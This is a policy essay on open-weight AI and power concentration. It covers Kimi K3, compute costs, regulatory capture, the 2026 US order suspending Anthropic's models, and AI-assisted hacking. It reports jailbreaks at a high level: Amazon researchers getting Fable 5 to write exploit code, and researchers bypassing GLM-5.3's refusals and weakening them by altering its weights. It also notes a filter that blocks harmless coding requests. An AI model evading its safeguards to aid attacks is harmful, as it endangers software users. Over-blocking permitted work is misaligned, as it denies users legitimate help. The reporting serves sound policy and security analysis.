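Moonshot released K3 in MXFP4, a smaller format that uses about half a byte per parameter. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* puts the weights at roughly 1.4 terabytes, and Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要?*, puts them at about 1.5. The weights alone would therefore fit on ten or eleven H200s, but the model also needs working memory for the text it is handling. Raymond estimates that running K3 at a useful speed takes 12 to 16 of these chips and costs 100 to 200 million yen, or very roughly a million dollars. A large company or university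 could consider spending that much, but hardly any individual could.

K3 is cheaper to run than its size suggests. It has 896 groups of parameters called experts and uses only 16 of them for each piece of text, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. This saves a lot of calculation but no memory, because the next piece of text may need different experts and the server has to keep all of them loaded.

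Most people who use K3 will therefore rent it. Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean were ready to support it on the day Moonshot published the weights, according to *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是"每人可用"的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026). Renting an open model can be very cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. Someone who can't afford a server can still use a large open model, but has to trust a host with their data.

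Mint's *Are open-weight AI models like Kimi available for anyone to use?* points out that weights are of little use without the computing power to run the model for users. Computing power also matters in competition between organisations that all have the weights. Suppose a hospital runs one copy of K3 on a server with 16 chips, and a cloud company uses 16,000 chips to run about a thousand copies. If each copy can check a program for security flaws in an hour, the hospital can check 24 programs a day and the company about 24,000.

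The difference may be even larger in practice. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than ordinary users. This was a quick comparison rather than a measurement, but even a hundredfold difference would matter.

Extra copies of a model help with some jobs more than others. A thousand copies can look for flaws in a thousand programs at once, but they can't finish a task a thousand times faster if each step depends on the one before. One copy is enough for many purposes, such as translating letters for a council. The number of copies matters much more in the situation Forethought worries about, where AI replaces the soldiers, officials and engineers a ruler used to need. Publishing the weights would let everyone run the same model, but a few organisations could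 still run far more copies of it.

### Building the next model

*Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reports that along with K3's weights, Moonshot published a technical report and three of the tools it used, including one that spreads work efficiently across many chips. These help other developers more than the weights alone would. But Digital Trends notes that Moonshot hasn't released all its training data or every part of the training process.

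Chips are a bigger obstacle. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, one of the leading open models of spring 2026, with 9.7 × 10²⁴ basic arithmetic operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training takes about 280,000 chip-days, or 90 days on 3,100 chips. The hospital's 16 chips can run K3, but they would take about 48 years to train a model like V4-Pro. The calculation leaves out failed experiments, data and salaries, and V4-Pro wasn't the best model in the world.

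V4-Pro also used little training compute by frontier standards. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which Epoch labels speculative, is nearly seven times as large. If developers can stay within several months of the frontier with so much less compute, more companies and governments could afford to build near-frontier models than the cost of the largest training runs suggests. But they would still need thousands of chips, which the release of another developer's weights doesn't provide.

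Open models could make a difference here by helping with research. According to 吕, K3 did as well as Anthropic's Fable 5 at optimising kernels, cutting one kernel's running time from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds. Anyone with K3 can use it to get more out of their chips. A large company can do the same with far more chips, so everyone's efficiency might improve without changing who is ahead.

### Who owns the infrastructure

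Some critics think the debate about weights overlooks most of what makes AI companies powerful. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker accept that open AI can let people inspect, reuse and build on a system. But they argue that openness doesn't by itself bring democratic control or real competition, because a few companies still have most of the computing power, data and paid labour needed to build large models and run them for many users.

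They also argue that openness can strengthen those companies. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, free software that many researchers have used to build AI models. Outsiders who use a company's tools improve them for free, learn skills the company can hire for, and produce work that fits easily into its products. The companies can also point to their openness when they ask governments not to regulate them.

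K3's release gives this critique some support. 张 argues that the businesses selling computing power gain the most from it, because a free model that needs a very expensive server creates demand for servers. Nvidia, the main seller of the chips in those servers, also leads an alliance of companies for open and secure AI, but its most important software is less open. After Huang defended open weights, an Anthropic employee asked him on X why he didn't open-source CUDA, the Nvidia software that many AI programs depend on. Other users mocked the question, understandably, since Anthropic keeps its models closed, but it was a good question because CUDA makes it harder for customers to switch to competing chips.

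An essay in the magazine Truthout makes a similar criticism of both main letters of July 2026, arguing that neither the companies' letter on open weights nor the employees' statement on pacing would change who owns AI. The first would let more people use models and the second would help governments slow their development, but the same investors and executives would still own the data centres. Some of these critics therefore prefer public ownership or antitrust law.

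The critics are right that releasing weights doesn't distribute the means of making new models, but it does put some competitive pressure on the owners of infrastructure. Anyone can adapt an open model to run on another maker's chips, whereas only the developer can do that with a closed one. Huawei announced on K3's release day that the model ran on its Ascend chips, and Moonshot's technical report describes tests on chips from Nvidia and another supplier. Small hosting companies can also sell K3 alongside large cloud providers, which they couldn't do with a model whose owner refused to license it. Any new host still has to buy chips, however.

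Widder, West and Whittaker also don't show that keeping models closed would leave power less concentrated. If a few companies own the data centres either way, a library that rents a server from one of them is better off when it can choose which model to run.

### What does spread

Openness advocates can accept most of this and reply that they never expected a hospital to become a frontier lab by downloading a model. Their goal was to stop a few suppliers from setting everyone's prices, seeing everyone's data and cutting off anyone they chose, and published weights serve that goal quite well.

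The evidence is strongest on price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that the closed model Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, about two and a half times as much as the open model GLM-5.2 at $6.12. In a similar comparison, the closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as the open V4-Pro at 28 cents. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but didn't use the developers' own services to run the open models, and other hosts may charge different prices.

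These prices help explain why open models bring in only about 4% of the revenue in the Mozilla figures that Krikorian cites. Closed models earn roughly twelve times as much for the same amount of work, a gap well within the range of AISI's price differences.

The revenue figure can support both sides. Customers are keeping money they might otherwise have paid to a closed supplier, and openness advocates promised lower prices. But developers also need revenue to train models. If open models bring in only 4% of the money, their developers have to fund the next model from other businesses, investors or governments. Users of open models gain power over what they pay, but most of the income that could finance a new frontier model still goes to the closed companies.

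Cheap models put pressure on others only if they can do useful work, and until recently many couldn't. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, which is surely an exaggeration. They are more impressed by GLM-5.3 and K3, which they think can do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. They also say competition has made this an exciting time to be a customer.

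Privacy depends on who runs the model. AISI points out that an organisation can host an open model privately, without sending any data to the developer. A hospital with its own server can keep its data in-house. A smaller clinic that rents the model has to show its data to a host, but it can choose one it trusts or one subject to its own country's courts. With a closed model, the clinic has to accept whatever arrangements the developer offers.

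Continuity may be the most certain benefit of open weights. AISI describes open models as a dependable base that providers can't change or withdraw. If one laboratory finds that an open model gives dangerous medical advice in certain cases, another can repeat the experiment two years later with exactly the same weights. The developer of a closed model may have changed or retired it by then. Some safety research also requires access to the weights, so closing all models would make it harder for outsiders to check what AI companies say about their own systems.

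These benefits mostly limit market dominance. A small group using unreleased models and a thousand times the compute to try to take over a state would still have a large advantage over everyone else, even if they all had K3.

### Dependence on Chinese developers

Even for ordinary customers, independence depends on where the next good open model comes from, and for now that is mostly China. In Epoch's scores from spring 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was about 8 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, while gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released in August 2025, was about 19 points behind. An American business that switched from Kimi K2.6 to gpt-oss-120b would be more than twice as far behind the frontier. The comparison is a little unfair to American developers because Epoch had no score yet for Google's newer open model, Gemma 4, and Meta has since published Muse Glimmer. But Chinese models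 scored highest among open models in recent hacking tests, with K3 leading in the British and American government tests and GLM-5.3 in Epoch's.

An American company that switches from a closed American model to an open Chinese one depends less on its supplier but more on relations between the two governments. Beijing can't take back weights the company already has, but it could stop several competing developers at once from publishing new ones. Washington could punish the company for using a Chinese model.

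It also has to trust a model whose training it can't fully inspect. Researchers can study the weights and retrain the model, which is more than Anthropic or OpenAI lets them do with their closed models. But to find a hidden loyalty, Forethought recommends also examining the training data and the code that produced it, and Moonshot hasn't released all of that. There is no public evidence that K3 has such a loyalty, but a ministry that wanted to use it for defence planning would struggle to rule one out.

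The Chinese developers may depend on the companies they are supposed to free people from. White House officials accuse Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips as well as distilling Fable. Digital Trends noted in July that Moonshot hadn't publicly responded. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than the American models. A developer can't copy a skill from a closed model's answers if the model refuses requests that call for it. If the accusations are true, open models stay close to the frontier partly because their developers can copy from the closed American models that advance it, and effective measures against distillation and chip smuggling would leave open models further behind.

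Chinese open models still offer some protection against a gatekeeper. A European ministry that kept a tested copy of K3 on its own server could keep working if it lost access to its closed American model. But if Beijing also stopped new releases, that copy would fall further behind the models that the American companies and the Chinese government were using.

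## Whether frontier regulation checks powerful actors or protects them

Even when weights are published, a few companies keep the newest models and most of the chips, so safety advocates want the law to restrain those companies directly. Critics object that regulation may instead protect the companies from competitors, or give officials unchecked power over AI. Events in 2026 gave more support to the worry about officials.

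### How a rule can help the companies it regulates

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. A rule can help large companies just by costing every company about the same. A lawyer who spends a month on a safety report charges a start-up as much as a large company, but the large company spreads the bill over far more customers. Licences protect established companies more directly, because a newcomer can't sell anything until the regulator approves it, while its competitors go on selling the models they already have.

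Regulators also need to understand the technology, and many of the people who understand it best work for the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because it changes quickly, the industry knows much more than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who recognise their ignorance ask those companies for help, and the companies stand to gain or lose from the advice they give. The officials may come to see the problem as the industry does, even if no one acts in bad faith.

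Industries threatened by AI could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, universities, health care providers and media companies. If they captured the regulator, it might protect their work from AI rather than protect AI companies from competition. The paper adds that large technology companies have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of asking for new barriers.

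### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture in AI comes from David Sacks, who co-hosts the podcast *All-In*. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the show that people he trusted had heard Anthropic's Dario Amodei predict that the company might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that Amodei had said anything like it. Sacks repeated his charge that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). He predicted that AI models would queue for approval, as Americans queue for driving licences at the DMV, while China's developers carried on without such limits.

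Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on the specific rules. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, usually by exempting developers with low revenue, low training costs or less capable models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power because of the compute it needs, but thought open models only partly solve this, since they also need compute.

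Kahn mostly sides with Amodei. He grants that big restaurant chains probably cope with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison makes AI regulation look a little better than it should. The aviation-style regulator Anthropic wants would screen each advanced model, while health inspectors don't have to approve each new dish. There are also only a handful of frontier AI developers, whereas San Francisco could lose a hundred restaurants and still have plenty of choice.

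Sacks's point about queues is probably his best, because delay can cost more than paperwork. A start-up that spends $5 million a month and waits three months for approval would spend $15 million before it could sell anything. An established company waiting just as long would still have income from its previous model. But this is an argument against slow approval of small developers, most of whom Amodei would exempt.

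### What a fixed audit cost does to large and small developers

To see how much an exemption can help, suppose that an independent audit costs every developer $2 million a year and that the law exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold and counts affiliates' revenue, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). A large company therefore can't qualify for the exemption by setting up a small subsidiary. SB 53 doesn't require an audit; the audit, its price and the first two companies in the table are invented. Anthropic's revenue is the annual rate that Bloomberg reported in August 2026.

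| Company | Annual revenue | Audit's share of revenue without an exemption | Audit's share with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $20 million | 10% | None |
| Mid-sized developer | $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 0.003% | 0.003% |

The exemption removes a cost that could have ruined the start-up. It doesn't help the mid-sized developer, which pays about a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic does. But that share is a third of one per cent, which is unlikely to drive a company out of this business. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a frontier training programme in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars. If the audit cost $20 million, the mid-sized developer would pay 3.3% of its revenue and have more reason to complain.

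Published estimates of compliance costs are mostly lower than the assumed $2 million. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters report to the government. Officials expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* Three trade associations called the estimate far too low, and the head of a payments company guessed a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

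AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* estimates that complying with New York's RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in later years. At $100 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $281,000. These estimates are weak evidence because they come from asking language models to read the bill. Official estimates can also be badly wrong, and *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* reports that federal auditors found one for a different rule too low by as much as $270 million. All the AI figures are predictions, but they would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more before paperwork became a serious barrier next to the cost of training.

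### Whom the thresholds miss

A revenue threshold protects small companies, but it also exempts a rich company that sells nothing. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that an earlier version of the bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute, which would have included research companies with no revenue, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. Exempting such a company looks harmless to someone worried about competition but is a serious gap to someone worried about a coup, because a company that keeps its best model entirely to itself has the exclusive access that Forethought warns about.

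Definitions can also be too broad. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends thorough outside audits and defines a frontier developer to include any company that significantly extends a frontier model's abilities, for instance through further training. Without a size exemption, that could include a small company that improved a downloaded copy of K3.

The AI Alliance, which opposed the RAISE Act, called it unworkable for the open-source developers it covered. The act requires developers to report incidents including unauthorised use of a frontier model, according to the National Law Review, but a developer that lets anyone download a model has no list of authorised users and can't see how people use it. Unless a legislature writes separate duties for open releases, the law favours closed models even when an open developer is large enough to afford compliance.

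### Chip controls favour those who already have chips

Exemptions for small developers don't help them get chips. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that Amodei's preferred remedies of chip controls, mandatory testing and action against distillation all favour whoever already owns the compute. It also asks who will write the rules and what they will mean for small companies and for countries that try to build AI without anyone's permission.

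Chip export controls clearly protect American developers as a group from foreign competitors. A Chinese developer that can't buy Nvidia's best chips has a harder time catching up with Anthropic, whatever Amodei's motives are. It's less clear that the controls protect large American developers from small ones. A start-up in California can still buy chips, and might find them cheaper if Nvidia couldn't sell them to China.

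### What the companies got from lawmakers

If frontier safety laws were good for established companies, those companies would probably support them. Anthropic often has, but much of the industry fought New York's RAISE Act. Several technology trade associations signed the opposing letter in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. A political fund backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman spent millions against Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state assembly, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group that supported the bill.

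The laws that passed were weaker than earlier versions of the bills. Transformer reported that New York's proposed fines were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the amounts in the final law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version of SB 53 that required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't require them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that across the states, the strictest bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law.

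*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that industry also did much to shape the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which leaves companies considerable freedom in how they comply. Meta still refused to sign the code.

This looks more like companies avoiding restraint than keeping out start-ups. Either could count as capture, but lawmakers should loosen the rules for newcomers if they keep out competitors, and make them stricter if they barely restrain the leaders. A weak law doesn't prove capture, because a governor might weaken a bill at a company's request or because he sincerely thinks it would drive jobs out of the state.

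There is still little research on regulatory capture in AI policy. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one possible mechanism, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical information. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, then used language models to extract the evidence each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law.

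Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of capture through information. But a company can also persuade officials in private meetings or pay for research that a university later cites. The study also counts citations, which don't directly measure influence. It reviews earlier work that found businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules, but also a study of 854 federal rules that found agencies left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment.

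### The June 2026 directive

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had released three days earlier. The order applied inside and outside the US and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners could use it, for defence against hackers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

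Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Willison (2026) ran a program that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute that evening. The model responded at 9:57 pm but was unavailable by 9:59, less than five hours after the order arrived. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to verify their users' identities.

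The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that CNN learned the evidence came from Amazon. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

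Anthropic says the danger was small. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. If so, the order kept foreigners from using abilities that a Chinese company's model already had. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outsiders have little other evidence because the order gives no reasons.

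Some technologists blamed Anthropic's own warnings for the export ban. A Financial Times analysis found that about five in every thousand words Anthropic and Amodei wrote in 2026 were about risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Sam Altman, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). If Anthropic was using fear to win helpful regulation, as Sacks claims, the plan backfired.

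The order ended in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos again, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that about 100 organisations regained access. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day, after almost 19 days offline. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a "fragile truce".

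In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff to help them and computing power for their research.

Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, though sharing models with the government before release was supposed to be voluntary. Gold reports that OpenAI, which faced similar limits on GPT-5.6, didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default".

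### What the order showed about closed models

The order showed that a government can cut off worldwide access to a closed model in one evening, without going to court or publishing its evidence. Kahn cites Financial Times reporting that Britain then began assessing what it would lose if American companies' best models became unavailable.

It also showed that one company's private report can help take another company's product off the market. Amazon had little to gain here because it sells access to Anthropic's models, but a rival could try the same thing.

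The dispute doesn't look much like a regulator serving the company it regulates. The settlement fits the idea of capture better, since Anthropic will now supply staff and computing power to the officials who test its models. Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the current proposal, severity depends on how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it.

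Large companies would write a standard that governments might later apply to their smaller competitors. But having no standard didn't help small companies either. With an agreed scale, Lutnick's department would have had to explain why Amazon's discovery was serious enough to justify the order. Letting start-ups, universities and open-weight developers help draft the standard would reduce the risk of regulatory capture without losing this benefit.

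### The dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration when the June order arrived. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The administration also ordered restrictions on government agencies' use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic sued, and a judge threw out the directive, according to Geo News, which reported on 1 July that the company was still pursuing its case against the Pentagon.

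Anthropic could set conditions because the government depended on it for access, and this is one of the better arguments for closed models. If the Pentagon had held a copy of the weights, it could have retrained the model and used it however it liked, with no supplier in a position to object. Openness advocates usually worry that a company will cut off a hospital or a start-up, but a company can also use that power to limit what an army does with its model.

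Anthropic's refusal is an unreliable restraint on the Pentagon, which could turn to a less demanding supplier. Its executives are also unelected, and an official might reasonably say that Congress and the courts, rather than a software company, should decide what the armed forces may do. The refusal is easiest to defend as a temporary measure until Congress acts.

A judge overruled the government in the Pentagon dispute, but the June order ended in a negotiation with the department that had imposed it. Anthropic might have won in court, but it had lost its newest product, and hundreds of millions of people had lost access. A company in that position has a strong reason to accept the government's terms, even if it thinks the order is wrong.

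### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had restricted access to its own models before the government did. In April 2026 it decided that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It offered the model through Project Glasswing to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

To a critic, this restricted release looks like exclusive access with a plausible justification. Anthropic chose whose software was important enough to protect, and anyone it left out had to wait. The partners could learn about flaws in widely used programs before the public did, and a list of unrepaired flaws is as useful for attacking as for defending. Anthropic's own employees had access too. A company that wanted a private advantage would also hold back the model, choose who could use it and keep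 the details secret, so an outsider couldn't easily tell which motive was at work. Even if Anthropic's leaders are honest, someone planning to seize power would have good reason to pressure or infiltrate a company in this position.

Anthropic's supporters can answer that a general release would have given attackers the model's hacking abilities on the same day as everyone else. Repairing software takes time, and an attacker may need only one of the many flaws that defenders have to fix. Forethought, which worries about exclusive access more than almost anyone, also recommends giving hacking abilities to defenders first. The restriction was also partly temporary. Two months later, the public got Fable 5, a more advanced model with most of the hacking abilities blocked. Open models were some months behind, so the partners' advantage wouldn't have lasted indefinitely.

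This is a convincing case for restricting Mythos, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should have been the one to choose who got it. Each of the hundred partners sees only its own use of the model. A bank that uses Mythos to test its software can't see what Anthropic's employees do with it, and Anthropic can cut the bank off. Outsiders could more easily tell whether Anthropic was restricting the model responsibly or for its own advantage if it published its reasons for choosing partners, let rejected applicants appeal to someone else, said when the restriction would end, and let an independent auditor examine how Anthropic itself uses the model.

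Since June, Anthropic has coordinated with the government on giving Mythos to more Glasswing partners, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5*. The government's involvement might stop the company from admitting a dangerous partner or favouring its friends. But a new applicant may need approval from both Anthropic and the administration, which already have access themselves and could agree to keep everyone else out.

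### Telling a check from a protection

A rule is more likely to check power if nobody can use it to pick favourites. If the rule uses a published threshold, a company can work out for itself whether it is covered. If access depends on being a "trusted partner", officials decide who qualifies, so a company that wants access has a reason to avoid criticising them. Where some access must stay restricted, the law can still specify what applicants have to show and require officials to explain refusals.

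Someone outside the department also needs the power to overrule it quickly. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a law could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to give a judge their evidence within a few days, and the suspension would lapse unless the judge renewed it. Small developers need this protection even more than Anthropic does, since few could survive nearly three weeks without their main product or get a cabinet secretary to negotiate.

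Regulators need oversight too. California relies on its legislature to update the definitions in SB 53, whereas New York lets regulators write rules themselves, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York can therefore keep up with the technology more easily, but a company also has fewer people to win over there. Regular hearings and published decisions would make it harder for companies to influence regulators quietly.

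AI companies and their critics already disagree about what independent reviews of the companies should make public. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an October Reuters report on the dispute. Some findings, such as instructions for a working jailbreak, have to stay secret. But if the public can't see whether a company passed and what the regulator did about it, outsiders can't tell whether the regulator is treating a large company more gently than a small one.

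The rules would also have to cover the government's own AI. Kahn mentions that the US could exempt models built for national security, though he thinks this is probably a bad idea. That exemption would let a president use the law to inspect every company's models while nobody inspected the army's.

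## How misuse of open models could affect who holds power

Governments tend to acquire sweeping powers during emergencies, and a criminal or terrorist with a downloaded model might cause such an emergency. Voters who would normally object to officials deciding who may use AI could then demand that they do. Publishing weights might therefore spread power for a few years but end up concentrating it. Whether this happens depends on how much damage attackers can do before defenders stop them, and on how governments react.

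### When attackers and defenders have the same model

The companies behind the July letter on Microsoft's website expect attackers to use advanced AI, so they want defenders to have comparable models for detecting attacks, simulating them and responding. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia argues that defenders who can't run advanced AI on their own machines lose time "at exactly the moment speed matters most". *when guardrails go wrong*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites the break-in at Hugging Face as a clear example, because investigators used an open model.

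In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei says wide access to AI models is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He gives the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and deliver COVID-19 vaccines.

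Both sides could be right, because the letter's argument about defenders is about hacking and Amodei's example is about disease. A model that finds a flaw in a program is as useful to the programmer as to the hacker, and once the programmer has written a fix, copying it to millions of computers costs almost nothing. But understanding a virus doesn't protect anybody until someone has designed, tested, manufactured and delivered a vaccine. The first COVID-19 vaccines were approved about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and much of the world waited far longer for a dose.

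The delay before open models catch up with closed ones therefore helps defenders much more in computing than in medicine. AISI put that delay at about four to seven months for hacking, which is long enough to repair a lot of software if companies use the time well. But it is shorter than the 11 months the COVID-19 vaccines took, and nobody can start making a vaccine against a virus they don't know about.

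### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it expected other models to eventually match Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, says that those models "have now arrived". The researchers tested GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had published in August, on isolated computers rather than live systems.

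One test asked models to build complete attacks on the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The difference is small enough to be chance. In a harder test, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks, Mythos Preview in 6% and Kimi K3 in none, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

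The researchers also tried a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, on two browser flaws that were already public. It combined them into a working attack after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40. A beginner might need more than 20 minutes, since professionals supervised the model.

GLM-5.3 often refuses harmful requests, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their usual safeguards. After the researchers altered GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals, it refused only 6% of harmful requests and could still do most of its ordinary work. They conclude that GLM-5.3's release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that defenders can benefit from it too.

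Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's warning serves its commercial interests. The site also found the altered version unsurprising, because similar ones are already common, and notes that running the full GLM-5.3 takes enormous computing power. The objection about computing power is weaker for the Flash version. In *a year to fix security*, the developer jyn acknowledges the financial motive but thinks Anthropic is right.

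Sources other than Anthropic also support the main finding. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already found that GLM-5.3 was the open-weight model most capable of hacking. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai has an interest in promoting its model, but Epoch AI, which sells none of these models, used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox.

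These tests show that a downloaded model can build an attack, but not how many people will use one or how much harm they will do. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, points out that finding a flaw is only one step, because the attacker in Epoch's example still has to get victims to visit the page. In early October he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, because more than a month after GLM-5.3's release there was little public sign of change. But a company may take longer than a month to notice a break-in.

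### Black October

Later that month, several serious flaws and attacks came to light within days of each other, and some security experts began calling the month "Black October". The most widespread problem was in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. Researchers working with AI had found two flaws that could let an attacker take over a website's server.

PHP's maintainers announced on 20 October that an urgent update was coming and released it the next day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. The US National Security Agency told website owners to install it immediately or go offline until they could. Many sites, including some run by governments, shut down as a precaution. The internet company Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws the update addressed.

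The repair came one day after the announcement, which is very fast compared with a vaccine, but it was still too late for some websites. Amazon reported that attackers were already exploiting the flaw on 17 October, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Hackening*. Details leaked before the update was ready, and the update didn't cover older versions of PHP, as Sundararajan explains in *Black October*. Volunteers did much of the repair work. The internet didn't collapse, though, and Lambert thought the strain on emergency responders seemed to show that the system was working.

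Open models were responsible for only part of this. The researchers who found the PHP flaws used OpenAI's closed models and Google's in-house ones, and they were trying to get the flaws fixed. Hackers did use open models in other attacks that autumn. The security company CrowdStrike found that they had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on 30 October, Lambert largely stood by his earlier view but admitted, "I'm nervous about it."

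Frequent attacks could concentrate power in large cloud companies even if governments did nothing. Microsoft repaired more than 1,400 flaws in its largest update ever, many of them found with Claude's help. A local council with an old website can't do that, and might decide that the only safe choice is to move its services to a large cloud company. Thousands of other small organisations might do the same. Open models could help the council's staff find flaws, but somebody would still have to repair them and keep the website running.

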